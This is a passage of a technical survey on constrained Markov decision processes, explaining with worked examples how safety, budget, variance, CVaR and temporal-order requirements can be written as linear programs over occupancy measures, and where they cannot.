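Etessami and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single choice among three actions. Action a₁ reaches the first goal with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Action a₂ never reaches the first and reaches the second with probability 0.8. Action a₃ reaches each with probability 0.5. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the probabilities of choosing the three actions, the program reduces to

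y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1,

chance of the first goal = 0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃,

chance of the second goal = 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃.

Setting a minimum for the first goal and maximising the chance of the second gives the following solutions.

| Minimum for the first goal | Best choice of actions | Chance of the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always a₂ | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | a₃ with probability 0.6, a₂ with 0.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | Always a₃ | 0.50 |
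| 0.55 | a₁ and a₃ with probability 0.5 each | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | Always a₁ | 0 |

Each percentage point added to the probability of reaching the first goal lowers the probability of reaching the second by 0.6 points up to 0.5, and by 5 points beyond that. An operator who sees only the solution for a minimum of 0.55 might not realise that lowering the minimum to 0.5 would double the chance of reaching the second goal, so it is worth solving the program for several minimums.

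Finding each solution takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Computing the whole trade-off curve exactly can take much longer, because the number of corners on the curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues construct models with two goals where this happens, so they give an algorithm that approximates the curve to any chosen accuracy.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

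Many tasks require reaching the goal without entering the danger zone on the way. For these tasks, Schmid and colleagues replace the bit with a three-valued memory that records "failed", "safe so far" or "succeeded". The probability of ending in "succeeded" is linear in the occupancy measure of the extended model, so a lower bound on that probability is a linear constraint.

However, this single probability does not distinguish entering the danger zone from safely missing the goal. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in danger, while a detour reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent stranded somewhere safe. Maximising the probability of "reach the goal and avoid danger" selects the shortcut, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, even though the shortcut has a 40% chance of ending in danger.

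*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) treats the two requirements separately. The agent maximises its chance of reaching the goal, subject to a minimum chance of never entering the danger zone. If that minimum is 90% and p is the probability of taking the shortcut, the constraint is 0.4p ≤ 0.1, so p is at most 1/4. The best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and reaches the goal with probability 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525. The constraint lowers the chance of reaching the goal from 60% to 52.5% and the chance of entering the danger zone from 40% to 10%.

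A separate safety limit brings back the problem of infinite counts. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can wait or go, and going leads to the goal or to danger with equal probability. If the agent must avoid danger with at least 90% probability, it does best by going in 20% of runs and waiting forever in the rest. No stationary policy does this, because an agent with any fixed positive probability of going at each step will eventually go with certainty, and otherwise it never goes. The agent can achieve the 20% by tossing a biased coin once, at the start, to decide whether to go.

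The flow constraints also exclude this solution. If w is the expected number of waits and g the expected number of times the agent goes, the equation for the starting state is w + g = 1 + w, so g = 1. The chance of danger is then 50%, and the program has no solution under the 90% limit. Etessami and colleagues could ignore policies that wait forever because waiting never helps to reach a goal, but it does help to avoid danger.

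*Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) solves this by adding an action that means "remain here for ever" wherever the agent can stay indefinitely. The action leads to a new terminal state. If r is the probability of taking it, the equation becomes w + g + r = 1 + w, or g + r = 1. The safety limit is 0.5g ≤ 0.1, which gives the correct values, g = 0.2 and r = 0.8. In the real system the agent has to remember that it has decided to stay, so the solution needs a little memory even though the policy in the extended model is stationary.

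Their program can constrain expected totals as well as probabilities. In their example, a machine must complete two jobs with probability 1. Running a job fast takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy, but fails 10% of the time and must then be retried. Running it slowly takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and always works. If expected energy is limited to 20, both jobs must be slow, and the expected time is 6. If the limit is 30, the machine can run the second job slowly and attempt the first one fast with probability 5/6, which reduces the expected time to 49/11, or about 4.5.

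We can check this with the flow constraint for the first job. If f and w are the expected numbers of fast and slow attempts, the job is finished exactly once when 0.9f + w = 1. The solution has f = 10/11 and w = 2/11, which uses 20 units of energy and 16/11 units of time. The slow second job adds 10 units of energy and 3 units of time.

### Failing on purpose

A minimum probability of success allows some runs to fail, and an agent that minimises cost will fail in whichever way has the lowest cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-step problem. One action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with probability 0.5, so in half of all runs the agent takes the action that always fails.

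The same thing happened in their simulations of a robot that had to reach a target with probability 0.6 while using little power. In the simplest of four environments, successful runs had an average cost of 16.38. Failed runs averaged 0.96, mostly because the robot stayed near its starting point. Raising the required probability changed how often the robot set out but not how it drove when it did.

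This behaviour is correct for the problem as stated, since the linear program gives a saving on a failed run the same weight as any other saving. That may be acceptable for a delivery service, but few people would accept an aircraft crash to save fuel. The 2026 paper therefore counts only the cost of the safe runs used to meet the required probability. In an environment with a narrow gap between obstacles, this change reduced the average cost of a successful run from 16.23 to 14.31, because the robot's permitted failures now came from attempts at the gap. The problem is still a constrained MDP, but the state has to include the cost so far, which makes the model much larger.

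### A limit of zero

When the permitted probability of danger is zero, the constraint becomes

Σₛ,ₐ P(danger|s,a) x(s,a) ≤ 0.

No term in this sum can be negative, so a limit of zero forces every term to be zero. The agent can then never take an action that has any chance of leading directly into the danger zone. A zero limit therefore forbids the same state-action pairs whether we count first entries or all visits, with or without discounting.

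The list of forbidden actions can extend well beyond the edge of the danger zone. If every action on a narrow ledge carries some risk of a fall, the agent must not step onto the ledge, so any action that might take it there is also forbidden. The flow constraints rule out all these actions automatically. We can also find them without a linear program. We mark the danger states as bad, delete every action that might lead to a bad state, mark any state with no actions left as bad, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. Etessami and colleagues use the same pruning rules for goals that the agent must reach with certainty, starting from the states that cannot reach a target. The rules depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

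This makes a zero limit robust to errors in the estimated probabilities, but very sensitive to which transitions have nonzero probability in the model. In the working/hazard example, the limit forbids "fast" whether the chance of a hazard is 0.2 or one in a billion. If every available action carries a one-in-a-billion risk, no policy satisfies the zero limit, though many might satisfy a limit of one in a million. An agent that must learn the transitions by trial and error also can't know which state-action pairs to avoid before it has tried them.

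### Limiting expected visits instead

Adding memory makes the model larger, so designers often limit expected visits in the original model instead, which is safe for a danger zone. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. Here the events are being in the zone at step 1, at step 2 and so on, and the sum is the expected number of visits. If that number is at most 0.1, the chance of ever entering the zone is at most 10%. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work by Ono and colleagues that replaces the probability limit with an additive one in this way, and notes that most work on probability limits relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

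How much stricter this constraint is than necessary depends on how visits cluster. In the four-step example, the bound is 0.528 and the true probability is 0.488, so a limit of 0.5 expected visits would narrowly but wrongly reject "always fast". If a robot that strays into the danger zone typically spends 20 steps there, a limit of 0.1 expected visits allows it only a 0.5% chance of straying. Counting entries instead of time spent inside removes most of the excess strictness, as long as the robot seldom re-enters.

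Expected visits cannot substitute for the probability of reaching a goal. Requiring at least 0.9 expected visits to the charger does not guarantee a 90% chance of reaching it, because a policy can meet the requirement by visiting the charger ten times in 9% of runs and never in the others.

### What discounting does to a probability

Most reinforcement learning software uses discounted costs, so a designer may assign a cost of 1 to entering an absorbing failure state and limit the discounted total. This total is always lower than the probability of failure and can be far lower.

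Suppose that the agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step, and let γ = 0.99. In the long run, it is certain to fail. The discounted cost is

Σₜ 0.99ᵗ · 0.01 · 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ = 0.0099/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 0.50,

with the sum starting at t = 1. The reading of γ as a chance of continuing explains the number. At each step there is a 1% chance that the agent fails and a 1% chance that the run ends, and failure comes first about half the time. So 0.50 is the correct probability of failure for a task of random length that averages 100 steps, but not for a machine that runs until it breaks.

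Discounting gives late failures almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. This agent satisfies a limit of 0.01, but an agent that has a 2% chance of failing at the first step and is safe afterwards does not.

We can correct for this if there is a deadline H. Any failure by step H has weight at least γᴴ, so a discounted limit of d guarantees that the probability of failure by step H is at most d/γᴴ. To guarantee 1% over 500 steps with γ = 0.99, d must be about 0.000066. For early failures, this limit is far stricter than 1%, since it allows only a 0.0066% chance of failing at the first step.

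Discounting therefore lowers the count, while repeated visits raise it. Whether an error in the count is dangerous depends on whether the constraint sets a maximum or a minimum.

| What the constraint counts | Maximum on danger | Minimum on reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| First entries | Exact | Exact |
| All visits | Safe but may be too strict | May accept policies that rarely arrive |
| Discounted first entries | May accept certain failure, if it comes late | Safe but rejects late arrivals |
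| Discounted visits | May be wrong either way | May be wrong either way |

Forejt and colleagues make a similar point about totals, such as the expected time to complete an algorithm, which discounting does not capture accurately. The total-visits and per-time-step measures avoid this distortion. A limit on the chance of ever failing may not be useful for a system that runs forever. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) notes that, under mild assumptions, the probability that such a system stays safe at every step is zero. The designer then has to limit the chance of failure over a set period, such as 1% per year, or limit how often failures happen.

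### Continuous states

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so its occupancy measure has infinitely many entries. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem of reaching a target by a deadline while staying safe as an infinite-dimensional linear program. The unknown is not an occupancy measure but a value function V, which gives the best achievable probability of success from each state. It is 1 on the target and 0 in the unsafe region. Everywhere else, the program finds the smallest V such that

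V(s) ≥ the expected value of V at the next step, for every state s and action a.

The planner solves one such program for each time step, working backwards from the deadline. Value functions and occupancy measures are linked by duality, and Etessami and colleagues point out that their program can be derived from the dual of the standard one for values.

Kariotoglou and colleagues make the program finite by restricting V to weighted sums of a fixed set of functions, so that only the weights are unknown, and by imposing the inequality at a random sample of states and actions. The restriction alone gives an upper bound on the best achievable probability, but with sampling the bound holds only with high confidence. An upper bound is less useful for safety than a lower bound, because the policy the planner recovers may succeed less often than the bound, so its actual success rate has to be checked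 separately, for example by simulation.

Dividing the space into a grid is simpler but introduces errors of its own. The 2024 paper by Schmid and colleagues planned for a simulated vehicle on an 11 by 11 grid, with a required safety of 90%. On the grid, the plan was exactly 90% safe and had a cost of 3.63, while the safest possible policy was 94.7% safe and had a cost of 11.87. In the continuous simulation, the same plan was only 86.35% safe. The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues bounds this loss of safety for systems whose transition probabilities vary smoothly, and a planner can add the bound to the required safety in advance. The bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the grid cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

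## Which resource budgets are linear, and can overruns and rare large losses be limited too?

A budget limits the agent's use of a resource such as fuel, money or machine wear. Each action uses some amount and the amounts add up, so a limit on expected total use is a linear constraint, with c(s,a) equal to the amount that action a uses in state s. As with danger zones, the constraint limits only the average, but people often care about single runs, which may use far more.

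### Average budgets

The total-visits measure suits a budget for a whole task, and the long-run average measure suits a budget per hour. A limit on a ratio also fits. "At most 2 units of energy per delivery" becomes

expected energy − 2 × expected deliveries ≤ 0,

which is linear because both expectations are. It limits the ratio of the two averages, so a run with few deliveries may still use much more than 2 units for each.

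Several resources need one constraint each. Suppose that every hour a drone can make a delivery, fly a survey or stay on the ground.

| Activity | Earnings | Battery charge used | Rotor life used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Survey | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the drone may use at most 2 units of charge and 1.6 units of rotor life per hour on average, the best plan is to deliver 40% of the time, survey 40% and stay on the ground 20%. This plan earns 5.2 per hour and uses both budgets in full.

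Solving the program also gives a price for each limit, which is the rate at which earnings would rise if the operator relaxed it. Here the prices are 1 per unit of charge and 2 per unit of rotor life, so extra rotor life is worth buying for less than 2 per unit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these are the shadow prices of resource allocation. At these prices, a delivery uses resources worth 4 + 2 = 6 and a survey 1 + 6 = 7, so both activities break even. As in the working/hazard example, the prices alone do not determine how often to do each one.

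An agent that must learn the costs and transition probabilities can repeatedly solve the linear program with its latest estimates. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, also adjust the limits each round to match the remaining resources. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy then grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods, though the new bound includes a problem-dependent constant. The resulting policy still meets its budgets only on average.

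### What an average budget allows

A policy that spends nothing in 90% of runs and 100 in the other 10% exactly meets an average budget of 10, but an operator who goes bankrupt at 100 would want a stronger guarantee.

Markov's inequality provides one without any added memory. If the cost C is never negative, then

P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C]/b,

because runs that cost b or more contribute at least b times their probability to the average. To keep the chance of spending 100 or more at 1%, it is enough to keep the average at or below 1. But this is ten times stricter than the original budget, and it rules out a policy that spends exactly 10 in every run and never comes near 100. No better guarantee is possible from the average alone, since a policy that spends 100 in 1% of runs has an average of exactly 1.

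Much work on safe reinforcement learning nevertheless defines safety by the average. For example, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that every policy the agent tries during training has an expected total cost of at most a threshold d.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives a small example in which the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent. The budget is 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a steady action, which costs 3, and a gamble, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

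| Policy | Average cost | Chance of staying within 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always steady | 5 | 50% |
| Always gamble | 5.5 | 50% |
| Steady after spending 1, gamble after spending 3 | 5.25 | 75% |
| Gamble after spending 1, steady after spending 3 | 5.25 | 25% |

After using 1, the agent can take the steady action and stay within 5. After using 3, it can stay within 5 only if it gambles. If the state does not record past use, the last two policies have the same occupancy measure, so no constraint on that measure can distinguish the policy that stays within 5 75% of the time from the one that does so 25% of the time. A limit of 5 on average use rejects the policy that most often stays within 5 and accepts only "always steady", which exceeds 5 half the time.

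To make the requirement linear, we add the amount spent so far to the state. Let u₁ and v₁ be the probabilities that the agent has spent 1 and then chooses the steady action or the gamble, and let u₃ and v₃ be the same for 3. The flow constraints are u₁ + v₁ = 0.5 and u₃ + v₃ = 0.5, and

chance of staying within 5 = u₁ + 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₃.

The average cost is also linear, at 5 + 0.5(v₁ + v₃). A planner can therefore limit either the average cost or the probability of staying within budget, and optimise the other. If the agent must stay within budget with probability at least 0.6, the lowest average cost is 5.1, at v₁ = 0 and v₃ = 0.2. The agent then gambles with probability 0.4 after spending 3.

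The general construction works for any non-negative costs in whole units. With a budget of B units, the state records either how much remains, from B down to 0, or that the agent has overspent. Costs are never negative, so overspending is permanent. The "overspent" level is therefore like a danger zone that the agent can enter only once, which makes "overspend with probability at most d" a linear constraint. The number of states grows by a factor of B + 2.

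*Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, by Xu and Mannor, uses the same construction for a minimum total reward. At the last step, the agent receives two rewards. The first is the accumulated total, and the second is 1 if that total meets the target and 0 otherwise. The problem of maximising the expected first reward while keeping the expected second reward at or above α is an ordinary constrained MDP. Xu and Mannor also show that randomisation never helps an agent that only maximises its chance of meeting the target, but may help when that chance is a constraint, as it did with the limit of 0.6.

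The same constraint also limits a quantile of the cost, known in finance as value at risk. For example, the 95% quantile is at most 80 exactly when the chance that the cost exceeds 80 is at most 5%. Minimizing the quantile is harder because the cost level to track is not known in advance. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) solves a series of probability problems and updates the target level after each one.

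### Never overspending

If the chance of exceeding the budget must be zero, the same pruning rules as for a zero limit on danger apply to pairs of state and remaining budget.

In the working/hazard example, suppose the agent may meet at most a certain number of hazards, counted without discounting. The best policy is to work fast until the agent has met that many, and carefully from then on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are as follows.

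| Hazards allowed | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 12.93 |
| 2 | 14.62 |
| 3 | 15.60 |
| No limit | 16.95 |

When the hard limit allows one hazard, the expected discounted number of hazard visits is 0.643. The best policy under an average limit of 0.643 earns the same 12.93, because the two policies have the same occupancy measure in the original model. However, they distribute the hazards differently across runs. If we treat γ as the chance of continuing, 64% of runs under the hard limit meet exactly one hazard. Under the stationary policy with the same average, 41% of runs meet at least one hazard, and 15% meet two or more. A hard limit suits an operator for whom the second hazard is much worse than the first.

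Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning with discounted costs. They add a variable z to the state, which starts at the budget d and changes at each step by

z ← (z − cost)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the next step's costs, which count for less. With d = 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that spends 1 at every step keeps z at (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 and can continue forever. If it spends nothing for ten steps, z rises to 28.7, and it could then spend all of that in a single step without exceeding the budget. A discounted budget is a poor model of a fuel tank, even when the agent never exceeds the budget.

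Sootla and colleagues then remove the constraint and make the task cost infinite whenever z is negative. Any policy with a finite expected cost must therefore stay within budget with probability 1. Their software replaces infinity with a large number n, and they prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. But for any fixed n, the requirement is only a penalty, and a large enough reduction in task cost elsewhere could outweigh a small chance of overspending. The linear program can constrain the probability of overspending to be zero, so it doesn't need n.

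### The price of tracking a budget

A model with 1,000 states and a budget of 500 units grows to 502,000 states, which is large but often manageable. Counting a $500 budget in cents gives about 50 million states. The number of states grows with the budget in units, while the problem's description grows only with the budget's number of digits. Computer scientists call an algorithm pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of its input numbers but not in their number of digits.

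Xu and Mannor show that the problem is NP-hard, so we should not expect a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. The agent considers the items one by one. Taking an item earns its value, but the agent survives with probability 1/2 to the power of the item's weight, and failure brings a loss so large that the total can't reach V. An agent that takes items of weight 1 and 2 survives with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is 1/2 to the power of their total weight, 3. So a suitable selection exists exactly when some policy reaches V with probability at least 1/2 to the power of W.

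Haase and Kiefer show more precisely that, if the agent can never return to a state, deciding whether some policy stays within budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, a class that contains all of NP. In their construction, each unit of the resource the agent uses gives it a small chance of winning immediately, but it loses if it exceeds the budget. It therefore tries to use exactly the budget while random events add to the total. Doing this is as hard as winning a certain two-player number game.

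If the agent can return to states and the requirement combines several limits on the total, such as "at least 40 and at most 50", the problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP. Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single limit is equally hard in this case. They also show that calculating the chance that a fixed policy stays within budget is at least as hard as any problem in NP, whereas calculating its average cost only requires solving a system of linear equations.

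These results concern budgets written as long numbers, and rounding often avoids the problem. Xu and Mannor round each reward to a multiple of some unit δ, which changes the total over T steps by at most Tδ. For a budget, rounding each cost up is safe. Over 100 steps, rounding up to the next 0.1 overstates the total by at most 10, which wastes at most a tenth of a budget of 100. Rounding up to the next 0.01 reduces the waste to at most 1 but makes the model ten times larger.

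### How large are the overruns?

A limit on the chance of overspending does not limit the size of an overrun. The following three policies have the same average cost but very different worst cases.

| Policy | Average cost | Chance of spending 100 or more | Mean of worst 10% of runs | Mean of worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every run | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in 10% of runs, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
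| 1,000 in 1% of runs, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

A 1% limit on the chance of spending 100 or more rules out the second policy but allows the third, whose losses are ten times larger.

If the operator has a natural cut-off, such as the size of a cash reserve, a linear constraint can still limit spending beyond it. The state already tracks the remaining budget, so we can count each unit the agent spends beyond the cut-off and limit the expected total. With a cut-off of 100, the expected excess is 0.01 × 900 = 9 for the third policy and 0 for the other two.

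Often there is no natural cut-off, so people limit the variance of the total cost or the mean of its worst cases instead. Neither limit is linear, and adding memory to the state does not make it linear. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for every history-dependent policy, there is a policy that uses only the state, the total so far and the step number, and gives the final total the same distribution. A model with this memory therefore passes the equal-occupancy test for any requirement on the distribution of the total. But variance and worst-case means still fail the mixing test, because the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between policies, whatever the state includes.

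### Variance

Suppose one policy always costs 0 and another always costs 10, so both have variance 0. If the agent picks between them with a fair coin toss, the average cost is 5, every run is 5 away from it, and the variance is 25. Both policies satisfy a variance limit of 16, but the coin toss violates it. If the agent instead picks the expensive policy with probability p, the variance is 100p(1 − p), which is within the limit only if p ≤ 0.2 or p ≥ 0.8.

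The formula for variance shows why:

Var(C) = E[C²] − (E[C])².

Both expectations are linear in the occupancy measure of the model with added memory, since that measure gives the probability of each final total. Subtracting the square of one linear function from another gives a concave function, meaning that its value at a mix of two points is at least the weighted average of its values at those points. Two policies can therefore each satisfy an upper limit on such a function while their mix violates it.

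*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses this formula to solve the problem approximately. The achievable pairs of E[C] and E[C²] form a polytope, although the pairs of mean and variance generally do not. If we fix the mean at m, "variance at most v" becomes E[C²] ≤ v + m², which is linear. The planner divides the possible means into short intervals, solves a linear program for each and keeps the best result. With whole-number rewards, the running time is polynomial in their size and in the accuracy required. Mannor and Tsitsiklis did not find an exact pseudo-polynomial algorithm for a general variance limit.

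They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has variance 0. In their construction, the run ends immediately with a total of 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and adds or subtracts each one. The variance is 0 only if this second total is also 0, which requires splitting the list into two parts with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every list.

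A variance limit is also questionable as a safety requirement because it penalizes totals above the mean as well as those below it. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and may then take or decline a further reward of 1. If it always takes the second reward, its total is 1 or 2, with variance 0.25. If the variance must be 0, the agent does best by taking the second reward only when the first was 0, so that its total is always 1. The limit therefore lowers the total from 2 to 1 in half of all runs and never raises it.

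### The mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by considering only the worst outcomes. At the 10% level, it is the average cost of the highest-cost tenth of runs. This average is never lower than the 90th-percentile cost, so if the CVaR is at most b, the chance that a run's cost exceeds b is at most 10%.

CVaR, here the average loss over the worst 10% of runs, fails the mixing test too. A policy with a loss of 1 on every run has a CVaR of 1. So does a policy with a loss of 2 on 5% of runs and 0 on the rest, because its worst 10% of runs are half 2s and half 0s. If a fair coin toss picks between the two policies before each run, the loss is 2 on 2.5% of runs and 1 on 50%. The worst 10% are then the 2.5% with a loss of 2 and another 7.5% with a loss of 1, which gives a CVaR of 1.25.

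To see the cause, we can write CVaR as a minimum over a cut-off t:

CVaR(C) = minₜ { t + E[(C − t)₊]/0.1 },

where (C − t)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or 0 if it does not. For any t, the mean of the worst 10% of cases is t plus the mean of C − t over those cases. If we replace negative values of C − t by 0 and add the excess from the other 90% of cases, the result can only rise. The expression in braces is therefore never below the CVaR. The two are equal when t is the cost that separates the worst 10% from the rest, because the replacement and the addition then change nothing.

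For a fixed t, the expression in braces is an expectation plus a constant, so its value for a mix of two policies is the average of its values for each.

| Cut-off t | Always 1 | 2 with probability 0.05 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum (CVaR) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

In each of the first three rows, the last number is the average of the two before it. The minimum does not follow this pattern because the two policies reach their minimums at different cut-offs, while the mix must use one cut-off for all its runs. A minimum of linear functions is concave, and *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) uses this to show that a large class of risk measures built from CVaR is concave in the distribution. Variance is also concave in the distribution, because it is the minimum over a of E[(C − a)²].

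CVaR is known in finance as a convex risk measure, but that convexity applies to averaging outcomes, not to choosing between policies at random. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains, for variance, that holding a share of two risky assets diversifies, while throwing a die to decide which distribution applies adds uncertainty. If the agent in the earlier example could incur half of each cost, its total would always be 5, with no variance, whereas a coin toss between policies makes the total 0 or 10. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves convexity in outcomes and concavity in coin tosses for a wider family that includes CVaR.

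An infimum of linear functions is concave, as the table illustrates. *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) describes CVaR as an infimum of functions linear in the loss distribution but concludes that it is convex in the occupancy measure, so its argument does not show that a CVaR limit gives a convex problem.

### Solving one linear program per cut-off

The formula also shows how to enforce a CVaR limit with linear programs. The CVaR is at most b exactly when some cut-off t satisfies

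t + E[(C − t)₊]/0.1 ≤ b.

For each fixed cut-off t, this is a linear constraint in the model with added memory. The planner solves one linear program per cut-off and keeps the solution with the highest reward. If costs are whole numbers, only whole-number cut-offs from 0 to b need to be tried, because the left side changes slope only at possible totals. A limit of b = 50 therefore requires at most 51 programs.

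With the two policies above and a CVaR limit of 1.1, the agent can choose the risky policy with probability at most 0.2 if the cut-off t is 1, and must choose it with probability at least 0.989 if t is 0. If the steady policy earns 5 and the risky one earns 6, the best reward is 5.2 with t = 1 and 6 with t = 0, so the planner uses t = 0 and always chooses the risky policy. An algorithm that started from the t = 1 solution and made only small changes would never reach the better one, because choosing the risky policy with any probability between 0.2 and 0.989 violates the limit.

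Searching only some values of the cut-off t can lose reward but can't violate the limit, because any solution that satisfies the constraint for one t has a CVaR of at most b. The memory needed is also modest, because the state has to track spending only until it reaches t. After that, each unit spent adds exactly one unit to the excess.

This use of added memory goes back to *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011), which reduces minimising CVaR, also called average value at risk, to solving an ordinary MDP with an extended state space. An agent that only has to minimise CVaR does not need to randomise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a fixed threshold, the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities, so some deterministic choice is always at least as good. When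 CVaR is a constraint, the best policy may be random, as with any other linear limit.

The method is harder to use in reinforcement learning than in planning. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that the extended problem has sparse rewards, so it is hard for the agent to learn which earlier actions led to a result. The paper proposes transforming the problem to address this.

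Some researchers have tried to avoid the search over cut-offs by working backwards from the end and dividing the risk level among the possible next states at each step. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show why this can fail even when only evaluating a given policy. The divisions chosen at different points have to be consistent with one another, and sometimes no consistent set of divisions exists.

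CVaR is hard to limit because it is not time-consistent. A plan with the lowest CVaR at the start may no longer have the lowest CVaR when the agent recalculates it halfway through, because the worst 10% of the remaining possibilities are not the worst 10% of all runs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the expectation and the worst case are the only time-consistent coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution. These are the extremes of CVaR, taken over all cases and over a vanishing share of the worst ones. Limiting the expectation gives an average budget, and limiting the worst case gives a budget that the agent must never exceed. Neither limit requires a search over cut-offs.

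### Limits on the cost of each step

A risk limit can also apply to the cost of individual steps. For example, an electricity company may care about its most expensive hours rather than its most expensive years. The long-run average measure gives the distribution of hourly costs without added memory.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR and related measures to step-by-step rewards in this way, weighting each reward by its share of the occupancy measure. The constraints are linear for fixed cut-offs, and the algorithm optimises the cut-offs together with the policy. But the set of acceptable occupancy measures is not convex in general, because the limit again requires only that the inequality hold for at least one cut-off.

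Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, obtain a linear problem by replacing the CVaR limit with a comparison to a benchmark distribution. Stated for costs rather than rewards, their requirement is that

E[(C − t)₊] ≤ E[(Y − t)₊] for every cut-off t,

where C is the agent's cost per step and Y is the benchmark's. Each of these inequalities is linear in the occupancy measure. A CVaR limit accepts a policy if at least one cut-off works, which gives a union of polytopes, and a union is usually not convex. The benchmark requirement has to hold at all cut-offs at once, which gives an intersection of half-spaces, and an intersection always is.

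If the benchmark takes finitely many values, the inequality needs to be checked only at those values, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. Between two neighbouring values, the right side is a straight line and the left side is convex, so the inequality holds throughout if it holds at both ends. Suppose an existing plant costs nothing in 90% of hours and 100 in the other 10%. The new policy has to satisfy two constraints. At t = 0, its average hourly cost must be at most 10. At t = 100, its expected excess over 100 must be zero, so no hour may cost more than 100. A policy that costs 10 every hour satisfies both constraints, but one that costs 1,000 in 1% of hours violates the second.

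Any policy that passes has a CVaR no higher than the benchmark's, whatever share of the worst cases the operator considers, because the inequality holds at every cut-off in the minimum. But having a CVaR no higher than the benchmark's at a single share isn't enough to pass. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of hours fails, although its CVaR over the worst 10% of hours is 100, the same as the benchmark's.

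## Which rules about order and timing become linear once the agent's state includes memory?

Rules about order and timing need a record of which relevant events have happened, rather than the running total that a budget needs. To fetch a key before opening a door, the agent must remember whether it has the key. To answer every alarm within two steps, it must remember how long an alarm has gone unanswered. If a finite record is enough to check the rule, adding that record to the state makes the probability of satisfying the rule linear in the occupancy measure. For rules about runs that never end, the model also needs some extra actions.

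### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for such rules. It starts from simple statements about the current step, such as "an alarm is sounding", and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and a few time operators. "Next p" means that p holds at the next step, "always p" means that it holds at every step from now on, and "eventually p" means that it holds at some step. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that.

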